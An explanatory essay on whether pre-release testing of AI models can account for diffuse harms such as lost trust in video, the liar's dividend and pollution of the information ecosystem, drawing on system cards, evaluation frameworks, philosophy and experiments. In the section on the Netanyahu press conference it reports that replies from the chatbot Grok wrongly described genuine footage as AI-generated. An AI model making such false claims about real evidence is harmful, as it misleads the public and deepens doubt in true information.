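# Can testing before release account for AI harms that no single output causes?

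## Release testing and harms that build up across many outputs

A pre-deployment evaluation is a test of an AI model or system before its developer releases it to users. In most of these tests, evaluators judge whether each output (a single answer, image, video or action) is acceptable on its own. Some of the harms that people fear from AI are not caused by any single output. If AI lowers trust in news, for instance, it will do so through a very large number of outputs, or because everyone knows that convincing fakes are possible. Researchers have proposed several ways to account for such harms when deciding whether to release a model, borrowing from environmental law, epidemiology and the auditing of social media, and every proposal has critics.

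A hypothetical company has built a model that makes short, realistic videos. Before release, its testers ask the model for faked footage of politicians, sexual content and violence, and filters stop nearly all of it. Over the next year, people use the model to make a few hundred million clips: a storm over a fictional town, a dog driving a tractor, a cheering crowd for a furniture advert. Hardly any of these clips harms anyone by deceiving them. Yet when someone shares phone footage of a real flood at the end of that year, many viewers assume that a computer made it, and people surveyed say they trust genuine video less than before. No single clip caused this change, and the testers would find no mistake if they rechecked their results.

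The case is invented, but its first half is close to normal practice. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), written for a real video generator, covers risks including deceptive content and the misuse of people's likenesses. OpenAI says its defences include automated detectors that scan video frames, scene descriptions and audio transcripts for forbidden material. Such detectors check each clip separately, so they would have nothing to flag in the dog or the storm.

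### The steps of a pre-deployment evaluation

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, separate exploratory evaluation, in which testers probe a system without a fixed plan, from directed evaluation. In a directed evaluation they pick a target such as a risk of harm, turn it into something observable, measure it, and judge the result against some standard of "safe enough". The details differ between companies, but the work usually goes something like this:

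1. Testers write a set of prompts, often ones meant to provoke a bad result.
2. The model produces an output for each prompt.
3. A grader, either a person or another AI model, judges each output against a written policy.
4. The testers add up the judgements into a score, such as the share of outputs that break the policy.
5. They compare the score with a threshold, or with the score of an earlier model.
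6. The company decides whether to release the model, to whom, and with what safeguards.
7. It publishes a system card, a document that describes the model and reports the tests.

OpenAI tested the image generator ChatGPT Images 2.5 with prompts meant to produce forbidden images. With one of the two versions of the model, 77.0% of the results were harmless images, filters blocked another 21.9%, and the remaining 1.09% were forbidden images that would have reached the user. With the previous model, 1.64% of the results were forbidden images that would have reached the user.

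These percentages should not be read as rates in real use. OpenAI warned that the prompts in its test of the previous model were deliberately difficult, so the results do not show how often users make such requests. Forbidden images are presumably far below 1% of everything users make. The 77% matters more here, because each of those images counts as a success regardless of how many similar images the world will see.

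Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one language model, gives a clearer example of thresholds and release decisions. Anthropic judged that the model met the lower of two thresholds, because it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the higher threshold, because it could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. It then released Fable to the general public with extra safeguards and limited Mythos to vetted users. Test results can also stop a general release. Anthropic gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity because its capabilities had grown so much.

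Some tests cover more than a single answer. Anthropic ran conversations of several turns and also had a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards run an influence campaign. That version scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. But the test appeared saturated, meaning that scores were too near the ceiling to be informative, and Anthropic called the result inconclusive. The campaign's targets were also simulated, so even this test of a whole campaign did not involve the public.

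### Diffuse harm and three examples of it

A diffuse harm affects a population and cannot be traced to any one output, user or developer. Many serious AI harms are not diffuse. In May 2023, after an AI-generated image spread on Twitter, several news outlets falsely reported an explosion at the Pentagon and the US stock market briefly fell. This affected many people, but it began with one image, and a tester could in principle have tried the prompt that produced it.

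A harm can also build up slowly without being diffuse. *Position* (2026), a paper on language models and well-being, argues that single-session tests miss harms that grow through repeated small nudges. Families of affected users describe weeks of mounting reliance, lost sleep and growing grandiosity, sometimes ending in emergency intervention. Testers who grade one reply at a time will miss this too. But these cases have a known victim and a record of the conversations, which is far more than anyone has for the flood video.

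Three harms that do fit the definition come up repeatedly in discussions of AI and public information. One is the erosion of trust. As synthetic video becomes common, people may grow unsure what to believe, and may start to doubt even established sources that have done nothing wrong. Chesney and Citron (2019), in *Deep Fakes*, a law-review article on realistic AI forgeries, predicted that trust in public and private institutions would suffer. They also expected news organisations to hesitate to use real, disturbing footage in case it turned out to be fake. That hesitation would harm the public even if no fake ever appeared.

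Chesney and Citron also named the liar's dividend, the benefit that a person gains by calling genuine evidence fake. They called it "different in kind" from the other dangers in their survey because the lie is a denial of something real, rather than a forgery that convinces people of something that never happened. A politician caught out by a real recording can say that a computer made it, and the excuse becomes more believable as the public learns what computers can make. The dividend therefore grows, in their words, "in proportion to success in educating the public", which is a problem because educating the public is one of the standard remedies for forgery. Kostas Vlachakis (2026), in *«Είναι AI»* ("It's AI"), collects cases of people dismissing genuine videos as fake, including cases involving Tesla and the Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu, and points to research on more than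 15,000 Americans that tested the idea.

The liar's dividend is the hardest of the three for release testing to account for, because the liar does not need an AI output. The liar only needs the model to exist and people to know about it, so better grading of outputs would not help.

The last example is pollution of the information ecosystem, the set of sources, channels and habits through which a society learns what is true. The worry is that unreliable synthetic material will fill it up. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of inaccurate AI text ending up in shared reference works such as Wikipedia. Hany Farid, a specialist in detecting manipulated media, estimates that half of the content widely viewed on the internet is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026). That is one expert's estimate, and a fake doesn't necessarily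 mislead anyone. But pollution depends on the proportion of unreliable material, which testing one output at a time can't measure.

### Three layers of evaluation

Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote their paper partly to address harms like these. They took the central idea from safety engineering. Engineers in industries with hazardous materials used to examine each component of a process, list the ways it could fail, and treat the sum as an assessment of the whole. That approach fails where software and people interact freely, because the interaction itself can cause an accident. The proposed framework therefore has three layers, each adding context: the model alone (capability), people using it (human interaction), and its effects on society (systemic impact). The paper uses misinformation as its worked example.

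| Layer | Question about misinformation | Possible measurement | Who is best placed to do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Does the model produce output that is false, and credible enough to mislead? | Checking outputs against reference sources; rating their realism | The developer of the model |
| Human interaction | Do people believe the output, and does it change their views? | Experiments and studies with users | The developer of the application |
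| Systemic impact | Does trust in the media fall? How much synthetic content circulates? | Population-level studies of trust; samples of what a society reads and watches | Governments, civic groups and other third parties |

A system can score high at one layer of evaluation and low at the next. A generated video of a cat scuba diving is false but fools nobody. A false paragraph in a confident tone may fool some readers, depending on what they already believe and whether the application labels the text as synthetic. Whether many misled readers lead to a misinformed public depends on factors outside the conversation, such as the strength of fact-checking institutions and the norms by which people share news. An effect can also be too small to detect in individual users and still show up across a society. In *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*, Weidinger and Isaac (2023)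 place 85.6% of existing evaluations at the capability layer and 5.3% at the systemic layer.

The last column reflects what each group knows and can do. Model developers understand their system and can change it. Application developers can see how customers use the product. Governments have a duty to protect the public and can keep a study going for years. Weidinger and colleagues add that these are matters of degree, and that one company often fills both developer roles. The scheme is still awkward for release decisions, because the company that makes them is usually not the body best placed to judge their effects on society. A sceptic might also point out that employees of a developer wrote the scheme, and that it left developers with primary responsibility for the testing they already did. But Weidinger and colleagues also wanted companies to be ready to delay or stop a deployment when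 an evaluation found a risk.

Evaluators can already study the systemic layer before release, through forecasts or the record of comparable technologies, so the layers are not stages in time. According to the paper's discussion of public trust, foresight exercises can anticipate a societal harm, and developers can act to reduce it in advance, but empirical measurement has to wait until enough people have adopted the system and some time has passed. The evidence then comes too late to guide the release, which Weidinger and colleagues concede is true of after-the-fact assessments in general.

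### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described this dilemma in 1980. He wrote that early in a technology's development, people can control it but know too little about its harmful consequences to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). He gave the example of cars. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used them, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution.

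Just before releasing an AI model, the developer can still easily retrain, restrict or shelve it, but has no data on its social effects because there haven't been any. A year later the data may exist, but those changes will be harder to make because customers, products and habits will depend on the model.

Regulators have succeeded in controlling some technologies, so the dilemma is not literally true of all of them. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation to find where the dilemma has been a problem in practice. Regulators did well when a new technology caused harm through a familiar mechanism, such as a known pollutant, or when operators built precaution into a small number of closely watched systems, as in civil aviation. They struggled when the mechanism of harm was new, when the harm depended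 on how people and institutions responded to the technology, or when the technology was too loosely defined to regulate as one thing. The article applies that last description to artificial intelligence, among other technologies.

On that evidence, diffuse harms to public information are among the harder ones to predict before release. A chemist can work out what a new engine will emit before anyone drives it, but developers have no comparable science for predicting how the public will react to a billion synthetic videos. The harm from the liar's dividend consists entirely of that reaction.

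Collingridge's practical response to the dilemma, as Genus and Stirling describe it, was to keep several options open, avoid reliance on any one technology, and prefer decisions that can be corrected when they turn out badly. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, cite him for the point that risks are easier to deal with when they are found before release. They also want monitoring after release, as in medicine, where reports to a US database of adverse events helped reveal cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination. This led to a warning and adjusted dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17.

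The comparison with vaccines is weaker for diffuse harms. A doctor can report a patient who fell ill soon after a dose, but nobody can report that a particular model's release made them believe a true video slightly less.

### Detecting, forecasting and preparing

Whether testing before release can account for diffuse harm is really three questions, and the answers may well differ.

The most demanding question is whether evaluators can detect the harm before release by observing it in the tests themselves. For a fall in public trust, this seems impossible almost by definition, because the public has not yet been exposed to the model. But evaluators might detect an ingredient of the harm. For example, they can test whether a model's videos fool people, or whether volunteers who watch many of them start to doubt real footage.

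Forecasting requires less. Evaluators would take measurements like those, add assumptions about how many people will use the model, what they will make with it and who will see the results, and produce an estimate with a margin of error. The estimate would depend heavily on those assumptions. Evaluators would also have to separate the model's contribution from that of every rival product already on the market, which may be harder.

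Finally, a developer or a government can prepare for a harm whose size it does not know. Before the release, it can measure how far people trust genuine video, so that later surveys have a baseline. It can give the model to some groups before others and compare them. It can also commit in advance to restricting or withdrawing the model if certain findings come in, although, if Collingridge was right, keeping that commitment would by then be difficult.

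## How acceptable outputs add up to harm

A model that passed its tests might still do harm for two reasons, which people often confuse. It may produce bad outputs so rarely that testers never see one, but produce many once millions of people use it. Or it may do harm without producing any bad outputs. More testing helps with the first problem but does very little about the second.

### Rare failures at scale

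Suppose testers try 10,000 prompts and the model fails on none of them. Its true failure rate, p, could still be above zero. If the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the model fails on at most about 3 in 10,000 prompts. If the model then produces a billion outputs a day, up to about 300,000 of them could be failures.

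That figure is an upper limit, and the true number might be zero. It also assumes that the test prompts resemble real use, which they often do not. Testers would need three billion results without a failure to lower the limit to one failure a day at this volume. That much testing is expensive, but the problem is well understood, and developers can run more tests, sample prompts more realistically, and filter outputs. When a failure gets through, someone can usually identify the output responsible.

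None of this helps with the flood footage, because no clip was a failure. Grey and Segerie (2025) similarly argue in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that what they call systemic risks can arise without any single AI system behaving badly.

### Small effects that add up

*The silent accumulation* (Šucha, 2026) borrows three models from environmental health to describe how the effects of contact with AI could accumulate. The effects might simply add up, stay negligible until exposure passes a threshold, or amplify one another. Šucha writes about attention, emotion and judgement rather than news, and he offers his claims about whole populations as hypotheses to test. The three models apply reasonably well to public information, although feedback and the mere existence of a capability can also cause harm.

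In the additive case, the total harm is the sum of the individual effects. Suppose viewers pause for one second over each synthetic clip to wonder whether it is real. Nobody would call one second a harm, but a billion pauses add up to almost 32 years of attention. *The Generative AI Paradox* (Ferrara, 2026) uses the phrase "epistemic tax" for burdens like this, meaning the extra friction and expense of establishing what happened, who said what and which sources to trust.

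A tester could in principle find an additive effect by studying single outputs, since every clip has a little of it. But the grader's policy has no entry for a one-second pause, so the grader records nothing, and the estimated total is zero however many times the clips are viewed. If someone did measure the pause, they could multiply it by the expected number of viewings. That assumes the thousandth clip affects a viewer as much as the first, which seems doubtful because people get used to things.

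### Thresholds

Imagine a television newsroom that broadcasts footage sent in by viewers. Its editors put up with some synthetic clips, most of which people send as jokes. Past a certain number, the editors give up on viewers' footage altogether, and 1,000 genuine reports that year never reach the air. Nobody knows the limit in advance, so suppose it is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 10,000 clips. Then:

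expected effect of one output = chance that it tips the balance × total harm

Here that is 1/10,000 × 1,000, or an average of a tenth of a genuine report lost for each clip. Nearly all the clips cause no loss, and one causes the loss of a thousand reports. A grader could not pick out that clip, because it looks like all the others and its effect depends on how many clips came before it.

The developer can assess its model's clips together, which is more useful than grading them one at a time. If the model will supply 2,000 of the clips that the newsroom receives, there is a 20% chance that one of them takes the total past the newsroom's limit, and the expected loss is 200 reports. But the developer would need a reasonable guess at the limit to calculate this, and real limits of this kind are rarely written down.

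### Combinations and feedback

Harm from synergy depends on several things working together. Ferrara describes synthetic content, synthetic identities and synthetic conversation as layers that make one another more credible. In early 2024, by his account, an employee in Hong Kong joined what seemed to be a confidential video meeting with senior colleagues, then transferred large sums to fraudsters who had assembled the meeting from public video and voice recordings. The harm had an obvious victim, so it was not diffuse, but it shows how synergy works. A phishing message, familiar faces, familiar voices and routine follow-up instructions presumably persuaded the employee far better together than any of them would have alone.

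The harm might be spread across an image generator, a chatbot that can write like a local resident, and a tool that posts comments. Each could pass its own tests, yet together they could fill a town's forum with fake residents. A grader checking each output would see only a pleasant photograph or a polite remark about parking. Testing combinations of products is possible, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Twenty products make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and a rival may release the product that makes a harmful combination possible only next year.

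Feedback occurs when an effect influences its own cause. Šucha gives the example of a person who hands decisions over to AI, finds unaided decisions harder through lack of practice, and so has more reason to hand over the next one. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) simulated a political campaign that spreads a fixed budget over 543 constituencies, the number in an Indian general election, to win as many seats as possible. In the first election, the campaign contacted 343 constituencies and left 48% of all constituencies below a minimum level of contact. It then learned from its contacts, which made it more certain about the places it already knew and more likely to return to them. By the fifth election, it contacted only 206 constituencies and left 74% below the minimum, while the share stayed at 48% for a simulated campaign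 that did not learn.

The figures come from chosen parameters and a single campaign with no opponent, so they are not a forecast. They do show that the neglect of most voters can be, in the book's words, "not a decision anyone took". Every message in such a campaign could be accurate and courteous, and a grader who read them all would find nothing to object to. Even a test of the whole campaign would miss the effect if it stopped after the first election, when the learning and non-learning versions still behave identically.

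### Harm from the existence of a capability

The ability to make realistic fake videos can do harm even if nobody uses it to fake a particular event. Fallis (2020), in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, argues that realistic fakes reduce how much information videos carry. He compares them to the harmless king snake, some species of which have nearly the same colouring as the venomous coral snake. Where king snakes are common, the colouring is a less reliable sign of venom, even though the coral snakes have not changed.

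Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, asks whether the damage comes from fakes that exist, people's ability to make them, or the likelihood that someone will. Existing fakes can't explain all of it. Harris imagines political opponents who are about to fake a video of a politician using a slur, but drop the plan because a genuine one turns up. No fake exists, yet viewers who believe the genuine video came very close to being fooled by a false one. Ability seems too broad an explanation. Skilled studios could fake video long before AI made it cheap, and anyone can lie, yet this hasn't made all video or all testimony worthless.

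Harris therefore settles on the likelihood of fakes, which depends on whether people have a motive to make them as well as the means. This is why fakes threaten a video of a politician using a slur more than one of the same politician uttering a platitude, which hardly anyone would bother to forge. A release safeguard, such as a filter that reliably blocks fakes of politicians, makes such fakes less likely, provided that rival models block them too. But a liar benefits from what viewers *think* is likely, and most viewers have never read about a model's safeguards. Harris also considers whether obvious fakes make people reluctant to believe things by reminding them what is now possible. If they do, the dog on the tractor does some harm because it is obviously fake.

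### The liar's dividend as a probability

The size of the liar's dividend depends on how much a viewer should doubt a genuine clip. Suppose viewers cannot tell fakes from genuine clips. This is a strong assumption, but *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of the evidence, cites research in which people did no better than chance. If 99% of clips of a given kind are genuine, a viewer with nothing else to go on should be 99% confident that any one of them is genuine. If the share falls to 80%, the viewer's confidence should fall to 80% too, even for a genuine clip of a real flood. Someone who wants to deny a true recording can then point to a 1 in 5 chance that it is fake, up from 1 in 100.

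Confidence falls less when the viewer has other evidence that the clip is genuine. Suppose it comes from a broadcaster that is ten times as likely to show a genuine clip as a fake one. This multiplies the viewer's starting odds by ten, from 99 to 1 or 4 to 1 to 990 to 1 or 40 to 1, so confidence drops only from 99.9% to 97.6%. The arithmetic supports Harris's advice to rely on trusted channels, though that advice helps broadcasters be believed much more than it helps a stranger who filmed something on a phone.

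Darapaneni and colleagues add software that tries to detect fakes. Let g be the genuine share, s the share of fakes that the detector catches, and f the share of genuine clips that it flags by mistake. For a clip that passes the detector, Bayes' rule gives:

confidence = g(1 − f) / (g(1 − f) + (1 − g)(1 − s))

If a detector catches 70% of fake clips and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones, an unflagged clip has a 97% chance of being genuine when one clip in ten is fake, and an 88% chance when three in ten are. Catching 90% of fakes would raise the 88% figure to 96%, but according to the book, detectors will probably fall behind as generators improve.

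Cameras can also sign recordings with a digital mark of origin that a forger cannot copy. This removes the dividend for signed footage but increases it for everything else, because viewers wonder why a clip has no signature. If 90% of genuine recordings are signed and 30% of all clips are fake, an unsigned clip that passes the better detector has only a 69% chance of being genuine. Someone who films a flood on an old phone that cannot sign recordings would therefore be less likely to be believed than before.

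All of this describes a reasonable viewer, and real viewers may differ. The book notes evidence that voters mostly do not update their beliefs in this way. Some philosophers also doubt that the threat is large. Atencia-Linares (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, accepts that fakes may make false signals more common but argues that the threat to knowledge might still be negligible. Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, argues that social norms around recordings make deepfakes much less worrying, and that the history of doctored photographs offers important precedents. The calculation cannot settle this because it gives only the direction of the effect, and the size depends on the genuine share.

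Testers can measure whether people mistake a model's clips for real footage, but not what share of the clips in circulation is genuine, because that depends on what everyone else makes and posts. A fall in that share may also lead to further falls, if witnesses expect not to be believed and stop posting what they film.

### Why nobody's output is the cause

Under a common test of causation, an act causes a harm only if the harm would not have happened "but for" the act. Trust in video would have fallen just as far without the clip of the dog on the tractor, or without any other single clip. By this test no clip caused the fall, even though the clips together did. The same problem can arise for the whole model, because if the developer had withdrawn it, its users might have made much the same clips with a rival's.

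The British philosopher Derek Parfit invented a case with this structure in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Sanchez (2014) quotes the case in *Harrassment, Racism, & "Harmless Torturers"*. A thousand torturers each press a button that turns a switch once on each of a thousand instruments, each attached to a different victim. The victims end up in severe pain, but no torturer has made any victim's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit thought the torturers still act wrongly, because an act can be wrong as part of a set of acts that together harm people. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, raised the same issue about the Chernobyl explosion and the Bhopal gas leak. Besides the deaths and illnesses, both allegedly had slight effects that many people could not perceive.

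Unlike the torturers, the people behind the flood video's reception do not know what they are jointly doing. A developer built a video model, a company put it in an app, users made jokes with it, a platform recommended the jokes, and viewers passed them on. Philosophers call it the problem of many hands when so many people contribute to an outcome that nobody seems responsible for it. The people affected are also poorly placed to complain. Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, points out that they often do not notice harm from AI, struggle to show what caused it, and may find their own share too small to be worth challenging.

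### Whether tiny contributions count

Several philosophers reply that a tiny contribution still counts because it carries a small chance of a large effect. *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (Budolfson, 2018) quotes Alastair Norcross's example about eating chicken. Suppose the average American chicken eater consumes 25 birds a year, and the industry cuts production only each time another 10,000 people give up chicken. One person who gives it up then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing a group of 10,000, which would spare 250,000 birds a year. The expected effect is therefore 25 birds a year, the same number that person would have eaten.

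Chappell (2021), in *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm*, defends this way of thinking. He argues that treating a tiny chance as zero is a rounding error, and that a system that responds to large changes must respond to some of the small changes that make them up. He also thinks that vague words mislead people. For example, trust in video can decline by small but real steps even though there may be no exact point at which the public "stops trusting" it.

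Budolfson objects that people often know more than the argument assumes. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000. Richard will print 25,000 next month only if sales this month exceed 18,000. A customer who knows Richard's sales history can be almost certain that this month's total will not be exactly 18,001, so the expected effect of buying one shirt is practically zero, rather than the roughly one extra shirt that averaging over the step might suggest. Budolfson thinks real supply chains have reliable slack of this sort, which absorbs most individual choices.

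Chappell had already answered an objection of this type in *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020). If the slack is too large for all the willing cooperators together to overcome, the group is powerless too, so it is no surprise that each member is. Otherwise, nobody has grounds to be so confident that one more person will make no difference. Whether this answer rescues the case for the individual shopper is still open to dispute.

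Budolfson's objection matters less for a company deciding on a release, because a release is more like a bulk order. A customer who buys 5,000 of Richard's T-shirts will certainly push him past 18,000, even if a customer who buys one might not. A developer likewise chooses whether to make hundreds of millions of clips possible, and slack that absorbs one clip may not absorb them all. The objection could therefore excuse the person who made the dog video without excusing the developer.

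Reasoning from expected effects is still hard to apply to a whole model. It requires a probability and a total harm, and a developer may know neither before release. It also requires an estimate of what users would do without the model. If they would switch to a rival, the release adds little harm, but every rival can conclude the same about its own release, much as each of Parfit's torturers could about his own act. And where a capability does harm merely by existing, it makes little sense to divide the total harm among outputs.

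### What a forecast would need

A developer can measure some of the necessary facts before release, while others concern the world that the model is about to enter.

| Pattern | What evaluators would have to know about the model | What they would have to know about everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | The average effect of one output, even if it is very small | How many outputs people will see, and whether the effect fades with repetition |
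| Threshold | How many outputs of the relevant kind it will add | Where the threshold lies, and how close other products have already brought society to it |
| Synergistic | How its outputs change the effect of other systems' outputs | Which systems people will combine it with, including ones not yet released |
| Feedback | How its behaviour changes as people respond to it | How people and institutions will respond, how strongly and after what delay |
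| Existence of a capability | How convincing, cheap and easy to misuse its outputs are | What rivals already offer, who has a motive to fake what, and how common viewers believe fakes to be |

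## How large the harms to trust and information are so far

Researchers have measured the liar's dividend more directly than lost trust or pollution because they can create it in an experiment. They show people a real scandal and the politician's claim that it is fake, then record whether people forgive the politician. Lost trust is harder to study because an experiment that shows people a few fakes or a warning can't reproduce ten years in a society full of fakes. Researchers measure pollution mostly by counting, and the counts depend on software that makes mistakes.

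### Staged scandals

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports the largest test, a set of five online experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant read about or watched a video of a real insensitive or embarrassing remark by one of four politicians no longer in office, two from each party. In four of the experiments, participants then saw either no response from the politician or a claim, written by the researchers, that the story was fake. One version of the claim appealed to uncertainty about what people can believe, and another blamed political opponents. Finally, participants rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

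Claiming that a written story was fake raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations when the politician invoked uncertainty and by 0.21 when the politician blamed opponents. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. A rise of 0.2 would move someone from the middle to above about 58% of people.) In the first experiment, about 44% of people who read the story and got no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also read the politician's claim that it was fake. Blaming opponents raised support most among voters in the politician's own party, but it also raised support among the other party's voters.

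In three of four tests against video, the claim produced no detectable gain. The exception was a rise of 0.14 standard deviations when the politician blamed opponents, in an experiment run just after the 2022 US midterm elections. Chesney and Citron devised the idea of the liar's dividend with deepfakes in mind, so it is surprising that the lie worked better against written stories. Schiff and colleagues suspect that people find video harder to disbelieve. They also point out that the politician denied the written story but had to allege that someone had forged the video.

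A further experiment, with 2,996 people and written stories only, is the most relevant to judging AI's role. It compared the uncertainty claim with an apology and with a plain denial that did not mention misinformation. Claiming misinformation beat apologising by 0.10 standard deviations, but it beat the plain denial by only 0.06, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Politicians might therefore have gained about as much from a plain denial before generative AI existed. Schiff and colleagues acknowledge this. They add that plain denials may work better now than they used to because people are less sure of what they read, though their experiments could not test that.

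All of these data predate today's video generators. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% in February 2021 to 8% by November 2022. People who have since seen hundreds of synthetic clips may more easily believe that a real clip is fake.

A newer but much smaller experiment suggests that they do. In early 2024, Grohmann, Halle and Appel showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, a genuine video of one of two American state politicians slurring through a speech (*Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, 2026). Participants then read either an apology or a claim that the video was a deepfake. They rated the politician's leadership about 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale after the deepfake claim. Their belief that the video was manipulated also rose by a little under one point on a similar scale.

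The 1.2 points probably overstate the dividend, because the comparison was with a politician who apologised for appearing drunk at work and so confirmed the accusation. Saying nothing would not have confirmed it, but the experiment did not include a politician who stayed silent. In the study's own breakdown, only 0.20 of the 1.22 points came from people believing the video was fake, so most of the advantage came from something else, perhaps from what the apology admitted. The study does show that a false claim can change what people believe about a genuine video, which the earlier experiments had given little reason to expect.

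False labels from someone other than the politician can have a similar effect. In *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, Hameleers and Marquart (2023) showed people an authentic political speech about the European Union's Green Deal, followed by a bogus fact-check calling it either inaccurate or a deepfake. Both labels made the speech less credible, and the effect lasted at least three days among the 788 people who completed the second survey. But people's views on the policy did not change, and they found the deepfake accusation less believable than the claim that the speech was inaccurate.

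### Real footage called fake

There are now plenty of cases outside experiments in which people dismiss apparently real footage as AI-generated. In September 2025, reporters asked Donald Trump about a video of someone throwing bags from an upstairs window of the White House. He said that AI had made it, although his press team had seemed to confirm hours earlier that it was real (Newsday, 2025). At the same event, he said, "If something happens really bad, just blame AI" (Smith, 2025, in Fortune). iNFOnews.ca's *Trump says video showing items thrown from White House is AI* carried a statement from Hany Farid, who found the shadows physically consistent and saw none of the usual signs of AI in the movement of the flags.

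The stakes were higher than with the bags when a Venezuelan minister suggested that AI had created a video, shared by Trump himself, of a US strike on a boat from Venezuela. Reuters' initial checks found no evidence of manipulation, according to a report collected by Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm in war. Venezuelan journalists then spoke to relatives and neighbours, who confirmed that 11 men had been killed, the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian reports. Most disputed videos have no such evidence beyond the footage itself.

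After the Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu gave a press conference on 12 March 2026, social media users claimed to see six fingers on one of his hands and took this as proof that he was dead and the video synthetic. Tuquero (2026), in *No, Netanyahu didn't have six fingers during his press conference*, counted five on each hand. But replies from Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, described the footage as AI-generated, and people met each further attempt to prove that he was alive with more claims of fakery, according to BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site. Unlike in cases of the liar's dividend, where someone dismisses real evidence against them as fake, the doubt here came from the public. Netanyahu wanted people to believe the video but could not persuade many of them, despite having a government's resources.

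By contrast, few commenters believed the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol when he said in July 2023 that an authentic leaked recording of him was AI-generated. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, coded 105 of the most-liked comments on his statement. Only 1.9% expressed belief in his claim and 91.4% expressed disbelief, often because the recording had inside jokes, local slang and overlapping voices that commenters thought AI could not yet produce. Commenters also cited his reputation. By comparison, 9.4% of the top comments on an actual deepfake of Sudan's army chief expressed trust in the post. Popular comments are a poor sample of a population, but the case suggests that dismissing real evidence as AI-generated does not always work. One of the commenters' best arguments no longer holds, however, because AI can now do much of what they thought it couldn't.

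These cases show that people make such claims and that some succeed, but not how often, because journalists write about the striking ones and nobody keeps a list of genuine videos that people accepted. Even a claim that fails can take work to rebut. When people doubted a real video of the actor Mel Gibson criticising two Californian politicians, Lead Stories traced its origin and ran six AI-detection tools to defend it (*Mel Gibson Video Criticizing Gavin Newsom And Karen Bass Is NOT Fake*, 2026). "Verifying everything is incredibly exhausting, and not everyone can afford doing it," says the researcher Alberto Fittarelli in Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video* (2026).

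### Trust in true news

A deepfake can lower trust even among people it doesn't deceive. Vaccari and Chadwick (2020), in *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, showed British viewers a deepfake of Barack Obama and found that it left more of them uncertain than deceived. The uncertain viewers had less trust in news on social media. Falsely dismissing real information as fake seems to affect trust less. In experiments by Schiff and colleagues, a politician's false claim of misinformation did not measurably reduce trust in the media compared with silence, perhaps because few participants trusted the media to begin with (23% to 33% of those who saw no such claim). Grohmann and colleagues also found no effect on media trust.

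More worryingly, warnings about false content can also make people doubt true content. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) found that warned viewers were no better at spotting manipulated videos but were more likely to call any video fake, including real ones. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes and colleagues, 2024) tested fact-checks, media-literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. The interventions reduced belief in true statements as well as false ones.

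News organisations may lose readers who merely suspect that their images are AI-made. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) gave 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency's photograph or a matching AI image. The choice of image made little difference on average to demand for the outlet's newsletter. But many people wrongly believed that the real photograph was AI-made. People who thought an image was AI-made showed about 10 percentage points less demand and rated the outlet's quality lower by a similar amount, even when the photograph was authentic. This gap is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the experiment's other results, because the researchers randomly assigned images and labels but not beliefs. Readers who already thought little of the outlet may have been quicker to suspect its photograph.

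### Less trust, more reading

These studies mostly record what people say, but *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) also recorded what people did. In February and March 2025, the researchers randomly gave 17,199 readers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected German newspaper, one of two short quizzes. One showed pairs of pictures and asked which was AI-generated, and readers got 28% of the answers right on average. The other showed similar pictures and asked which country they were taken in, and readers got 88% right. For roughly 6,000 of these readers, the researchers could link the answers to later visits and subscription records.

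| Outcome | Difference between the AI quiz and the ordinary quiz |
|---|---|
| Concern about misinformation | Up 0.31 standard deviations |
| Trust across six news outlets and platforms | Down about 0.05 standard deviations |
| Stated willingness to pay for news | No detectable change |
| Visits to the newspaper's site in the next three days | Up 2.5% |
| Visits 16 to 20 days later | Up 0.7%, which could be chance |
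| Still subscribing after five months | Up about 1.1 percentage points |
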